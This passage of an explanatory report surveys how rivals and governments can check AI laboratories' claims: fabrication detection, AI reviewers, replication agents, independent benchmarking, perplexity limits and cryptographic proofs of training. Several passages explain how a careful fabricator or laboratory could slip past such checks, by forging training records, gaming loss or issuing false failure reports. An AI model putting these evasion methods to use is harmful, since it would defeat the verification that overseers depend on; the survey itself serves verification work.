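A program that recovers data from charts can also reveal when two charts share the same data. Sun and Xiao calculate how unlikely this is to happen by chance. If two unrelated charts have n points each, and each coordinate has b bits of usable precision, the probability that all the points match is at most:

2^(−2 × n × b)

With 20 points and 10 bits of precision (about three digits), the probability that all the points match by chance is roughly 10⁻¹²⁰. A single matching point means little, because its probability is about one in a million and a search through many papers compares far more than a million points. The odds are less extreme for smooth curves, such as a model's error falling during training, because neighbouring points are closely related.

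Matching data doesn't prove fabrication, because authors often show the same comparison model in several charts and sometimes plot the wrong file by mistake. A match is suspicious when the authors present the two sets as separate experiments. Sun and Xiao describe their program's findings as candidates for human review, not as accusations.

References are easier to check in bulk. A group led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University checked 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to articles that do not exist. Its system compared 126 million references with bibliographic records and searched four databases for those that did not match (CIDRAP, *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*). About 91% of its flags were correct. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026 (Retraction Watch,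 *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

Some AI papers also contain invented citations. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and Aldo H., 2026) tested a reference checker on invented citations that others had confirmed in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. The checker caught the great majority but missed some that closely resembled one real paper.

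An invented reference usually means that somebody let an AI model write the bibliography and didn't check it. The same person may have been careless with the results, so they deserve a closer look. But an invented reference is poor evidence of a plan to mislead a rival, because anybody with such a plan would probably cite real papers. Screening the text is also a poor way to detect such a plan. QUT (2026), an Australian university, reports that its researchers trained a language model to recognise cancer papers from paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made articles, and that it was right 91% of the time on verified examples. The model works because the mills reuse templates, which a laboratory writing a single false paper would not do.

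### AI models as error checkers

AI models can now do many of these checks at once, and Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that they are finding faults in decades-old papers. The models have improved quickly. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early experiment by Liu and Shah in which language models found the planted error in seven of 13 computer science papers.

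*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on published AI papers. In 60 papers, it flagged 316 possible mistakes, and human researchers confirmed 263 (83%). When the researchers planted 90 mistakes, it found 60%. It did best on formulas, where it found two-thirds, and worst on cross-references, where it found just over half.

The confirmed mistakes average more than four per paper, and the human researchers considered about a third of them substantive. Mistakes are so common in ordinary papers that finding one is almost no evidence of whether the author is honest. The direction of the mistakes is more informative. Several mistakes that all make the author's results look better are more suspicious than the same number in both directions, although honest authors can also produce this pattern because they tend to look harder for mistakes in disappointing results. An uncorrected mistake that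 makes a laboratory's own method look worse is more puzzling, because the authors had a strong reason to look for it.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues published a larger test, *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, in November 2026. They used AI models to insert 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a slightly wrong decimal to percentages that added up to more than 100. The researchers then gave the altered papers to 12 AI reviewing systems, along with unaltered copies to measure false alarms.

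On the machine-learning papers, the best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with long, detailed instructions, found 81% of the errors. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 51% with the detailed instructions, but only 11% with a one-sentence request for a review. On the unaltered papers, fewer than 10% of most systems' complaints were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable, and on machine-learning papers two-thirds of them were false.

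Instructions also determined whether a system did any calculations. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had the same tools in both versions of the test. It read the astrophysics papers without running any code when given the short request, and found 29% of the errors. It wrote and ran 21 scripts when given the detailed instructions, and found 61%, including 91% of the numerical errors. A competitor that wants a paper checked should therefore ask for specific calculations instead of a general opinion. Companies have since released stronger models, so these detection rates are probably out of date.

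### Fabricated papers in front of AI reviewers

Zubeldia and colleagues planted contradictions in real papers. AI models have been much worse at recognising papers whose results are entirely invented than at finding contradictions like these.

In *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues had GPT-5 write AI papers without running any experiments. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed them. The researchers set the pass mark using 200 real submissions to ICLR, another major AI conference, so that the models would accept about the same share as the conference did, 32%. The models accepted 67% of the fabricated papers that claimed extraordinary improvements, and 82% at a slightly lower pass mark. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) points out that these are not a real conference's acceptance rates for such papers, since all the reviewers were AI models.

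At least one of the three reviewers raised a concern about integrity in 40% of those papers, but they often gave a passing score anyway. Jiang and colleagues then gave the models 50 real papers and 50 fakes and asked only whether each was fabricated. The o3 model flagged 98% of the fakes but also 84% of the real papers. GPT-4.1 flagged 24% of the fakes and 12% of the real papers. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

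A program built to detect fabricated papers did better by looking only at tables of results. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) compared 1,012 human-written papers on language processing with 976 fabricated by GPT-4o, and found that AI models imitate the headings of a results table more convincingly than its numbers. The fabricated tables repeated values more often, and their numbers rose or fell more steadily down a column and had more uniform decimal places. Real tables showed uneven gains and more of the differences and percentages that come from comparing actual measurements.

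The best program tested caught 93% of the papers fabricated by GPT-4o and wrongly flagged about 5% of the human-written ones. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught only 22% of the fakes written by a newer model, GPT-5.2. Three doctoral students who looked at 50 tables did only moderately better than guessing.

Huang and colleagues did not include papers in which an AI model wrote up real experiments, so their program may partly be detecting AI writing rather than fabrication. It also takes the median over all of a paper's tables, which can hide a single false table, and somebody trying to mislead a rival might need to change only one.

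An auditor judges a paper more accurately when it can also see the records behind it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* tested an AI auditor on 800 examples of automated research, half of which had a hidden flaw such as training on the test data or reporting only the best of several attempts. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the code and the logs of every step. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* gives later figures of 54% and 82%.

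The likelihood ratio shows how much a warning from each of these checkers is worth. Here it is the share of bad papers flagged divided by the share of sound papers flagged:

| Checker and material | Bad papers flagged | Sound papers flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, fakes by GPT-4o | 93% | 5% | 17 |
| Huang and colleagues, fakes by GPT-5.2 | 22% | 5% | 4 |
| Jiang and colleagues, o3 | 98% | 84% | 1.2 |
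| Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 24% | 12% | 2 |
| *The More You Automate*, paper alone | 47% | 44% | 1.1 |
| *The More You Automate*, with code and logs | 78% | 30% | 2.6 |

Even with a ratio of 17, most warnings will be wrong when fabrication is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 papers are fabricated. The table checker would flag 93 of them along with about 535 honest papers, so only 15% of its warnings would be right. If GPT-5.2 had written the fakes, only 4% would be right. Such a program can help a rival choose which papers to read closely, but its warnings aren't enough to justify an accusation.

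### How a careful fabricator passes

All the checks that use only the publication compare its numbers with one another, with other publications or with what is possible, but not with the experiment. If a fabricator invents a complete set of results and calculates every average, error margin and chart from it, the numbers will agree. *LLM-REVal* (2025) likewise concludes that a peer reviewer can hardly tell whether a paper's discovery is real unless the paper contains contradictions or factual errors.

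Selective disclosure is even safer for the author, because every number is true. In *The More You Automate*, the auditor that saw only the paper detected 32% of the cases in which a system had tried several methods and reported the one with the best test result. It also flagged 25% of the sound projects for the same fault. The formula for the nerve agent GJ that Cassidy gave the Soviets would also have passed any check of its numbers.

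A laboratory or state trying to mislead a rival is also likely to be more careful than the average author. It employs people who know what real results look like, and it can run the same AI checkers on its paper before publishing and correct whatever they find. Suppose 70% of honest papers pass a strict check, because honest authors make mistakes, and 95% of careful fabrications pass. Passing would then be weak evidence of fabrication. As more honest laboratories screen their own papers, passing will become less useful for distinguishing the two.

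A rival can make fabrication harder by giving more weight to papers that disclose more. An author who publishes the answer to every question, the code and the full logs has many more numbers to keep consistent, and some depend on facts outside the author's control, such as how fast a particular chip runs. A rival with the means can then rerun the experiment. But an author could edit the logs to hide a flaw. *The More You Automate* edited some logs to match the flaws it had planted. Logs are therefore strong evidence only when the author had no chance to change them.

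## Repeating the work and testing the model independently

A false method won't work in another laboratory, even if a careful fabricator has made all the numbers in the paper agree. A competitor can therefore learn more by repeating the work, or by testing the finished model if it can get access, than by checking the paper's numbers for consistency.

### What a replication needs

The easiest way to repeat a study is to rerun the original code on the original data. This requires the code, the data, the right versions of the supporting software, and settings such as how fast the model adjusts during training. If the paper is about a particular model, it also requires the weights, which are the model's trained parameters. A rerun reveals programming mistakes and results that were made up rather than computed. It doesn't reveal invented data, because correct code run on a made-up data file will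 still produce the reported figures.

Rebuilding the experiment from the paper's description can expose invented data, but it costs more and the outcome is harder to interpret. Replicators should decide beforehand what will count as success. Suppose a paper claims that a new training method raises a benchmark score by 3 points, and that chance typically moves the score of a single run by 1 point. Comparing one run with the method to one without gives an estimate of the gain with a typical error of about 1.4 points, so a measured gain of 1.5 wouldn't contradict the paper. With five runs of each, the typical error falls to about 0.6 points, and a measured gain of 1.5 would be a good reason to doubt the claim.

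A replication can also fail because the paper left out a detail, even one that looks trivial. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests AI models, ran mathematics benchmarks on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answers. A tester who didn't know about the prompt might have accused Z.ai of inflating its results.

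Suppose that outsiders manage to repeat 60% of true results and 5% of false ones. A failed attempt is then about 2.4 times as likely if the result is false. A reader who began with a 10% chance that the result was false should raise it to 21% after one failure and to about 60% after three. The second figure assumes that the three teams failed independently. If they all lacked the same setting, the later failures add very little evidence. Asking the author for the missing detail first is usually worthwhile, although a company may refuse because it is a trade secret.

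### AI agents that repeat papers

Replication used to take weeks of a skilled researcher's time, so few people did it. AI agents are now reducing that time, and two benchmarks measure how well they replicate research.

*PaperBench* (Starace et al., 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference by writing the code, running the experiments and reproducing the results, without seeing the authors' code. The researchers broke the work into 8,316 requirements, and another AI model marked each one as met or not met. The best agent tested in 2025 scored 21%. Human researchers with doctoral training scored 41% on three of the papers after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts.

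These papers were presumably sound, so even experts can fall far short of repeating a genuine result in two days. The papers alone were also not enough to work from. The *PaperBench* team thanks 22 of the papers' authors for checking the marking schemes, clarifying their methods and sharing additional materials. A rival trying to replicate a paper can't expect that kind of help.

Running the full benchmark is expensive. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes a lighter version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades the agent's code without running it. This reasonably tests an agent's programming, but it can't show that a paper is false, because well-written code for a method that doesn't work would still get full marks.

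*CORE-Bench* (Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests the easier job of rerunning existing code. Its 270 tasks come from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent receives a paper's code and data, gets the code to run, and answers questions about the output. At launch, the best agent solved 60% of the tasks at the easiest level and about a fifth at the hardest, where it had to install all the supporting software itself.

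Scores at the hardest level then rose quickly. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 35.6% of 45 tasks for $73, or about $1.60 per paper. By June 2026 the benchmark was too easy to separate the best agents. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes how researchers read the agents' logs, removed or repaired faulty tasks, and tested again. The top agent solved every task, and the next four scored 97.4%. Scores still depended heavily on the software around the model, and GPT-5.4 scored about 44 percentage points higher with OpenAI's own coding tool than with the benchmark's own agent program.

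Agents with a perfect score on CORE-Bench may still fail to rerun other papers. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that the benchmark's tasks come from Code Ocean, a service that hosts research code in runnable form, so they favour work that was already reproducible. In some fields, more than half of computational results can't be reproduced even with the original code and data. REPRO-Bench, another benchmark, is closer to what a suspicious rival needs because it includes papers that reproduce badly, and the agent has to judge on a scale of 1 to 4 whether the main findings hold up. Agents have been much less reliable at this.

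### What cheaper replication changes for a deceiver

When a rerun costs a few dollars, a competitor can check every paper that comes with code instead of only the few that look important, which raises the chance of exposing a false one. In the earlier example, a false paper would gain its publisher $10 million but cost it $80 million if exposed, so publishing it would lose money on average once the chance of exposure passed 12.5%.

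A deceiver would probably respond by publishing claims that agents can't check. It could withhold the code, as most leading companies already do, or rely on private data or an unreleased model. It could also falsely report that a method failed.

Publishing a false success is risky because other groups will try the method, and the claim loses credibility as their attempts fail. A false report of failure discourages those attempts by making them look like a poor investment. Suppose testing a method costs $1 million, the method would be worth $20 million if it worked, and a rival gives it a 10% chance of working. The expected benefit is $2 million, which exceeds the cost, so the rival runs the test. If a laboratory falsely reports that the method failed, and the rival thinks such a report is four times as likely when a method fails as when it works, the estimated chance of success falls to 2.7%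 and the expected benefit to about $540,000. This is less than the test costs, so the rival cancels it and never finds out that the report was false.

A false report of failure is easier to refute than a false report of success once somebody tries, because one working version is enough. Someone who publishes a false success can blame each failed replication on a missing detail. But a false failure may go unchallenged because nobody has much reason to test it. Cheaper tests make checking more worthwhile. If agents cut the cost of the test in the example to $200,000, the rival should run it despite the discouraging paper. A competitor could also retest a few reported failures at random, including some that it believes.

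Agents don't help much with claims about very large training runs, because most of the cost is computing. At the speed and rental price implied by DeepSeek's V3 report, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $160 million. A rival can sometimes test for the same effect on a smaller scale, using 1% of the computing power, for about $1.6 million. But a small test can't refute a claim about an effect that appears only in the largest models.

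### Testing a finished model

Testers can evaluate a finished model without knowing how the developer made it, as long as they have good questions that the model hasn't seen. To check for contamination (test questions in the training data), they usually compare the model's scores on published questions with its scores on new or secret ones of similar difficulty. A model that has memorised answers will do noticeably worse on the new questions.

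In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table gives some of the scores.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
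| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Seen by few outsiders | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | Secret | 78% | 60% | 44% |

On the first three benchmarks, V4 is within about five points of Opus 4.6 or ahead of it. On the last three, it is 14 to 17 points behind. To combine such results, CAISI used a method that psychologists developed for school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

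1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800, so Opus would succeed about 76% of the time on a task where V4 succeeds half the time. Finally, CAISI finds when the best American models had an ability similar to V4's.

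CAISI's result is not evidence that DeepSeek published false scores. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, partly to check that it had set up the model correctly. The difference came from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek may have chosen benchmarks that made V4 look better, or it may have trained V4 on questions like the public ones, deliberately or not. V4 may also be weaker at long practical tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. The hacking benchmark supports this last explanation, because its questions are public and V4 still did badly.

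CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China and might like to see Chinese models behind. It fixed its set of benchmarks in advance to guard against picking favourable tests, but its choice of weights still affected the result. It weighted five subjects equally, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only benchmark for abstract reasoning, so that one benchmark counted as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together. Keeping PortBench's questions secret prevents the developer from cheating, but outsiders can't inspect them, so readers have to trust CAISI.

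CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, published in July 2026, found a similar difference. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored about 42% against 61% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. CAISI did agree with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding.

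CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's online service. This kept the secret questions from the developer and ensured that CAISI tested the model that the public can download. The same precaution would have caught the switch of versions in Meta's Llama 4 announcement.

Independent tests sometimes support the developer's claims. The Chinese company Moonshot presented its Kimi K3.1 Pro as roughly equal to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the independent firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 points, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra.

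The benchmarks themselves are often poor. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, which found that more than half either didn't define what they were measuring or used a contested definition. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI had reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed, and didn't have enough information to judge the other four.

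### How far behind depends on the measure

Analysts often summarize test results as the number of months one group of models trails another. These estimates vary widely, even when no one has manipulated the scores.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. In October, Barry made a similar comparison for cybersecurity alone, using GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026.

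| Who measured | Ability | Open-weight model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks of its choice | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 months |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
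| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

Raschka and Barry looked at different models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro wasn't available for download until November, so their figures are weak evidence that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. By CAISI's figures, GLM-5.2 was further behind in general ability, where it matched a model released six months earlier, than in hacking, where it matched one released four months earlier.

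The measured lag also depends on the date. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and it fell another 29 days behind by 3 December just because time passed. A small difference in score can also mean a large difference in days. Amazon's Ergo scored 323 to Kimi's 337, about 4% less, but Raschka puts it 177 days behind, because closed models improve in jumps when companies release new ones.

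Some estimates also come from very few tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) estimated the overall hacking ability of an earlier Kimi model from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and warned that the uncertainty was larger than for other models. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on that benchmark in this assessment and about 21% in one that CAISI had published two weeks earlier. Because results can differ like this, a laboratory that wants to influence a government can quote whichever measure suits it. A government that wants to know how far ahead its companies are should therefore ask for several measures and the range between them.

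### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as a safety measure that all laboratories could use. They would agree on limits and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A trustworthy shared measure would also make it harder to mislead rivals about progress.

To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a text piece by piece and records the probability p that the model gave each piece before seeing it. The loss is the average of −ln(p), and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. People often use the two names interchangeably, but perplexity can't be lower than 1, so the figures of 0.99 and 0.91 reported for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 must be losses.

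The measure sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't run out of hard questions as benchmarks do. Laboratories can also calculate it before the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Pachocki accepted that publishing the figures would help competitors by giving them "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

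Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing his own company's losses. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives his comparison of OpenAI's losses with the same models' scores on a general index of ability:

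| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rival who had seen only the losses would have thought GPT-4.5 the most capable of the four models and the other three nearly equal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

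Kaplan also objects that loss is easy to game. As 机器之心 explains, a laboratory could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product by changing how training ends, adding a second training goal, or leaving the test text in a format the model isn't used to. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a worse one does the laboratory almost no harm. To get a worse score on a test of the finished model, it would have to weaken the product or lie about the result. Kaplan is worried about laboratories that want to stay under a limit, but a laboratory that wants its rivals to think it is behind could use the same tricks.

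His remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push laboratories towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be less safe. Anthropic has an interest in which limit the industry adopts, but the table's figures are for OpenAI's models and support his point about reinforcement learning well.

A laboratory could also make its loss look better by training the model on the test text or choosing text that is easy to predict. At present, outsiders couldn't tell. OpenAI measured its losses on its own code, which nobody else has. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan notes that each company uses its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Claude Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 therefore doesn't show that it is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, whose loss is 0.761. Comparing laboratories by perplexity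 would require a common text that an outside body keeps secret, and that body would need access to each laboratory's models as they were before reinforcement learning.

### The least a laboratory can do

Even accurate tests of released models give only a lower bound on what a laboratory can do. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released by early December 2026, scored 179.4 on the company's version of the ability index. Internal models from September and November scored 181.8 and 186.3. A rival who judged Anthropic by its public models would have been at least two months out of date.

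Rivals may also underestimate the released models. CAISI tested several American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. A competitor testing the public versions would run into those refusals, and might also run the models with worse supporting software.

Outside evaluators can see more if a laboratory gives them internal access. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators say that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

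Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They could catch false claims about unreleased models that outsiders cannot test. But if Anthropic can still remove the evidence, competitors will have to trust the evaluators' findings without seeing it. METR warns that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so a competitor that saw it might have drawn a different conclusion.

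## Cryptographic proofs of how a model was trained or tested

Competitors who rely on outside evaluators have to trust them. Cryptography could let a laboratory prove some claims to anyone, and the strongest proofs would not reveal its model, data or code. Competitors could then verify such claims about an unreleased model without taking the laboratory's word for them.

### Fixing a file before anyone sees it

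Most of these methods start with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of digits called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

A laboratory can use a hash to make a commitment, which fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. It adds a long random number to the file, so that nobody can confirm a guess at the contents, and publishes a hash of the result. If it later reveals the file and the number, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether the file has changed.

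For a large file, the laboratory can hash each piece separately, then hash the hashes in pairs until only one is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the laboratory reveal one piece without revealing the rest. To show that a piece belongs to a file of a million pieces, the laboratory supplies the piece and about 20 hashes.

Commitments make logs harder to edit, because a laboratory that publishes a hash of its log every day can't rewrite an old entry when a reviewer asks to see it. But it can still commit to an invented log, or commit to ten models and reveal only the one that supports its claims.

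### Rerunning parts of a training run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to show that a developer really did the work of training a model. They had stolen models and outsourced training in mind, but a rival could use the same procedure to check a claim about training:

1. The laboratory starts from random parameters, or from an earlier model that has its own proof.
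2. During training, it regularly saves a copy of the parameters, known as a checkpoint. It also records the settings and which data it used at each step, with a hash of the data.
3. It encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and dates it.
4. The verifier tests whether the starting parameters look random, chooses some segments between checkpoints, and obtains the data for them.
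5. For each chosen segment, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, repeats the training steps, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The segment passes if the difference is below a set tolerance.

The verifier needs a tolerance because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which causes rounding differences that build up. Jia and colleagues trained a small image-recognition network for 78,000 steps and measured the error from repeating the training as a percentage of the distance between two networks trained separately from scratch. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.1%. Repeating the whole run, with the same starting point and the same data in the same order, gave about 95%, so the copy was almost as different as an unrelated network. A verifier therefore has to check short segments. Saving a checkpoint once per pass through the data, as many developers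 already do, kept the errors well below those from repeating the whole run.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computing as training the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) reports that later researchers found ways to forge records that could pass. A record that passes is therefore either honest or forged in a way the verifier doesn't test for. A forger can also make small changes that stay within the tolerance, and can predict which segments the verifier will rerun, because the original method picks those in which the parameters changed most.

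The method also assumes that a cheater wants to spend less than honest training would cost. That is reasonable for someone claiming a stolen model as their own, but a state that wants to mislead a rival might be willing to spend more.

### How many segments to check

A verifier who picks segments at random is harder to anticipate. Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments, 5% of them are false, and the verifier reruns 60. Each choice has a 95% chance of landing on a true segment, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is about:

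1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

Rerunning 60 segments takes 6% of the original computation. For DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, which cost about $5.3 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed, the rerun would cost about $320,000. The chance of detection depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run, so rerunning 60 segments would work just as well for a run of a million segments.

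Random checks are poor at finding rare falsehoods. If a verifier checks 60 of 1,000 segments and only one of the 1,000 is false, the chance of catching it is 6%. A laboratory could therefore probably hide a decisive dataset in one segment, though it would probably be caught if it overstated its training by 5%. The laboratory must also commit to the whole record before it learns which segments the verifier will choose, or it could prepare only those 60 honestly.

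### Proving what data a model learned from

Choi and colleagues tried to close some of the gaps in proof-of-learning by controlling the order of the data. The laboratory hashes every item in its dataset, combines the hashes with a small random number of its own, and hashes the result to get a seed that determines the model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the data. Changing one character of one document produces a different seed and a completely different order. The laboratory therefore can't design documents to push the model towards a chosen result, because it doesn't know in advance what state the model will be in when it sees them.

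The verifier then uses the fact that a model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the memorisation score is:

M(d, W) = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on d

The score should jump at the checkpoint immediately after the segment containing d. If it doesn't, the laboratory may not have trained on d when it said it did. Checking 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much compute as the training run.

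Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion, using four Nvidia A40 chips. They forged records in several ways:

| Forgery | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | A sudden jump in the parameters, and no memory of the earlier data |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | No jump in memorisation where there should be one |
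| Claiming data that the model never saw | Too many documents with low memorisation scores |
| Training on extra data in secret | A different result when the verifier reruns the segment |

The memorisation test could detect a laboratory exaggerating its training by claiming data it never used, even when only 5% of a segment was missing. If a laboratory instead added data in secret to hide how it gained an ability, the test can't detect the addition, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. Rerunning the segment can detect added data, but a modest addition to a few segments would still go undetected.

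This method faces two larger obstacles when used on a leading model in 2026. First, it doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own data during training, and recent models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning. Second, the verifier has to see the data, the parameters and the code, which a laboratory is unlikely to show a competitor. Choi and colleagues describe their tests as an "opening proposal" and don't claim to have proved them secure.

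The tolerance for numerical differences is easier to remove. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows how to make training runs on three types of Nvidia chip match exactly, by rounding intermediate results and correcting the very few that still differ. The paper demonstrates this for an image-recognition network with 23 million parameters and for further training of GPT-2. When an honest rerun matches exactly, a verifier can reject any difference.

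### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how this works for AI. The laboratory writes the model's calculation as a large set of equations and commits to the parameters and intermediate values. The verifier then asks random questions that the laboratory can almost never answer correctly unless the equations hold.

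Most of a language model's computation consists of long sums. In a procedure called sumcheck, a verifier can check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. In each round, the laboratory sends a short polynomial describing what remains of the sum, and the verifier tests it at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points. The system in Solberg's *Sable* (2026) draws the point from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so a false polynomial has practically no chance of passing. Usually the laboratory's program computes the random points by hashing its earlier answers, which lets the laboratory publish a proof that anyone can check later.

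*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses cryptographic proofs to show that a model with secret parameters reached a stated score on public test data. Such a proof rules out an invented score, but the laboratory could still have trained the model on the test answers.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by changing the order of events. An auditor decides what to measure, the laboratory commits to its model, and the auditor then chooses the test text. By then it is too late to train on the text, and the laboratory proves the model's loss on it. The name stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training, but the method proves only how the finished model performs. It would suit the shared perplexity measure that Pachocki proposed, since an outside body could keep the text secret and would not need access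 to the model. But a laboratory that wanted to look weak could still commit to a model whose loss it had deliberately made worse.

### How large a model these proofs can cover

Proofs of a model's output have improved quickly. In 2024 the zkLLM system needed about 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that has about 400 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg reports that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip and keeps the parameters secret. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that it requires 70 to 95 times the resources needed to run the model normally.

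| System | What it proves | Largest model (parameters) | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Processing of a text | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
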